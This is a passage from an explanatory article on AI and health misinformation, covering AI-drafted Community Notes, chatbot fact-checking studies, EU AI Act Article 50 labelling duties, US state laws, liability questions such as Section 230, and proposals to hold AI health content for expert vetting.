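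Other language models did most of the scoring and may have favoured writing like their own. But three people who compared 100 pairs of notes also preferred o3's in 87% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that human raters sometimes approved notes with useless evidence. For example, raters approved a note on a post claiming that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition, though the note linked to a page about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

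The experiment did not measure how much time AI would save on a live platform. AI could shorten the first wait of about ten hours, but most notes already stall because too few people rate them, and extra notes would compete for the same raters. Wu and colleagues advise against full automation and want a person to verify the evidence behind each note.

### Asking a chatbot to check a post

Instead of relying on Community Notes, users of X can ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true. Other people can see its replies, so an error may mislead readers who never asked. Glauser describes a preprint by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) in which ratings by Grok and Perplexity largely matched Community Notes. But the chatbots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that had been marked misleading in the notes. Some of those disagreements may have been due to mistakes in the notes.

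Community Notes submissions fell substantially when the Grok bot launched on X in March 2025. Some users may have asked Grok instead of writing a note, although the timing alone can't establish this. Such a shift would matter most for new rumours. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can help with myths people have already debunked but has little information about events still unfolding.

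A mostly accurate AI checker can still fail to help readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan, Yang and Menczer showed Americans political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT. Fact-checks by people significantly improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but ChatGPT's did not, even though it correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

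ChatGPT's errors and uncertain answers help explain this result. Participants became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its answer was uncertain. The experiment used an early model and political news, so the effect may differ in size for current health posts. Still, it suggests that a checker should avoid a vague "unsure" that readers may take as partial support.

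Platforms can also discourage people from sharing misinformation without judging individual posts. Glauser reports that Facebook adverts reminding people to consider accuracy reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among users who had shared it before. The study involved 33 million users but followed their behaviour for only an hour after the advert.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose that deepfakes are AI-generated, and do the same for text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The law places these disclosure duties on those users, although DeVerna and colleagues describe them as falling on platforms.

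These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the date EBU (2026) gives for the labelling requirement. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to Indicator. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The duty to disclose AI text does not apply to text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A European health department could therefore omit the label from a vaccine post if a nurse reviewed it and the department took editorial responsibility for it. If the department's software published the post without review, the department would have to disclose the use of AI.

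The exception requires review but doesn't specify how many errors the review must catch. A careful check against current guidance and a hurried approval could both qualify, unless regulators or courts interpret the exception more strictly. It also applies only to text, so a deepfake must still be disclosed even if someone has reviewed it.

A video of an invented cardiologist is harder to classify. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A seller might argue that an invented person resembles nobody, while a regulator might answer that the video imitates a real medical consultation. Either way, Article 50 concerns disclosure, so a labelled video can still make a false claim.

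### American state laws

California requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to offer tools that detect content their systems generate. The state's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems and their advertising from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the ban.

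That law clearly covers a chatbot that introduces itself as a registered nurse. It is less clear whether the law covers a recorded video of an invented cardiologist selling capsules, because the viewer isn't using an AI system. Nevada and Illinois passed narrower laws on mental health care in 2025. Nevada bars AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide such care, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy.

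### Who is liable

The publisher of a false message is usually the clearest target for a legal claim. US consumer protection law bans deceptive health claims in advertising whether a person or a program wrote them. It is harder to find the seller, who may be anonymous and live abroad.

A health department that sends a false message is easy to identify, and blaming the software is unlikely to excuse it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on wrong information from its website's chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a public body may have legal immunity that an airline lacks, so a resident who missed a vaccine because of a false message might not be able to claim damages.

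Platforms have stronger protection in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields them from liability for what their users post. A viewer harmed by a seller's video would therefore usually have to sue the seller rather than TikTok.

It is unsettled whether Section 230 also covers answers from a company's own AI. DeVerna and colleagues explain that the question is difficult because the user's prompt shapes the answer, but the company's model writes it. US courts may have to decide. In July 2026 *The New York Times* reported a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT had led to a man's near-fatal health crisis.

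According to DeVerna and colleagues, the Regional Court of Munich barred Google in May 2026 from repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite material instead of pointing to it. It also rejected the argument that Google could avoid responsibility by advising users to check the results.

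The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that rewrites web pages into medical advice. But the order was preliminary and contested, and it concerned damage to reputation. A patient would also have to prove that the advice caused an injury. The order has no force in American courts.

DeVerna and colleagues want US legislators to remove Section 230 protection for harmful AI-generated health content and to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Malpractice law compares a doctor's care with that of a competent colleague, so a court would need an equivalent standard for a chatbot. The patient would also need a record of the conversation, and doctors in the bromide case could not retrieve one. DeVerna and colleagues therefore also propose a right to access one's own health conversations with AI and a harm-reporting system like the one for drug side effects.

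Greater liability would encourage companies to prevent errors, but it could also lead them to refuse to answer many health questions. Those refusals would most affect people who have no doctor to ask.

### Holding AI health content for experts

DeVerna and colleagues also recommend that platforms withhold AI-generated health content from wide distribution until experts have vetted it and established its origin. A post promoting a false cure might then reach an account's followers but not a wider audience. TikTok's 2023 guidelines included a narrower rule that made posts warranting a fact-check temporarily ineligible for its main recommendation feed.

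Vetting every AI-generated health video would require many reviewers. TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by late November 2025 and more than 3 billion by mid-July 2026, an increase of about 7.3 million a day. If 1% of those were about health, experts would have to vet about 73,000 videos a day. At four minutes each, that would take about 600 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The true share may be well above 1%, and the reviewers would need medical knowledge in many languages.

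The delay would also affect correct information. Wu and colleagues found that misleading health posts surge around outbreaks and vaccine news, when people most need accurate posts. A queue would be longest at those times. Reviewers would still miss errors, and viewers might assume that experts had endorsed any video that was released.

The rule would treat people unequally. Someone who used an AI voice because of a disability would have to wait, while an influencer could make the same false claim on camera without delay. Where medical evidence is disputed, the choice of experts could decide which opinions reach the public.

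A US law that forced platforms to hold lawful posts for approval would probably violate the First Amendment. A California law required platforms to disclose how they handle certain categories of content, and a court has already found part of it unconstitutional. That ruling is relevant to TikTok's 2026 report to the state's attorney general. Platforms could still hold posts voluntarily, since they have wide freedom to choose what they recommend.

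The largest weakness of a hold is detection. If Instagram had held only the images it labelled as AI-generated in Indicator's audit, it would have released 90 of the 105 images without a check. The hold would mainly delay people who label their content honestly, including health agencies, and would give sellers another reason to remove the marks that identify content as AI-generated.

A platform could reduce these costs by vetting health videos only when they are about to reach a large audience, whether or not they appear to be AI-generated. With a threshold of 100,000 views, reviewers would have seen the "thermometer leg" deepfake before most of its 365,000 views. The platform could exempt agencies that name a reviewer and accept responsibility for each message, as Article 50 does for text. It could withdraw the exemption from any agency whose messages are repeatedly wrong.
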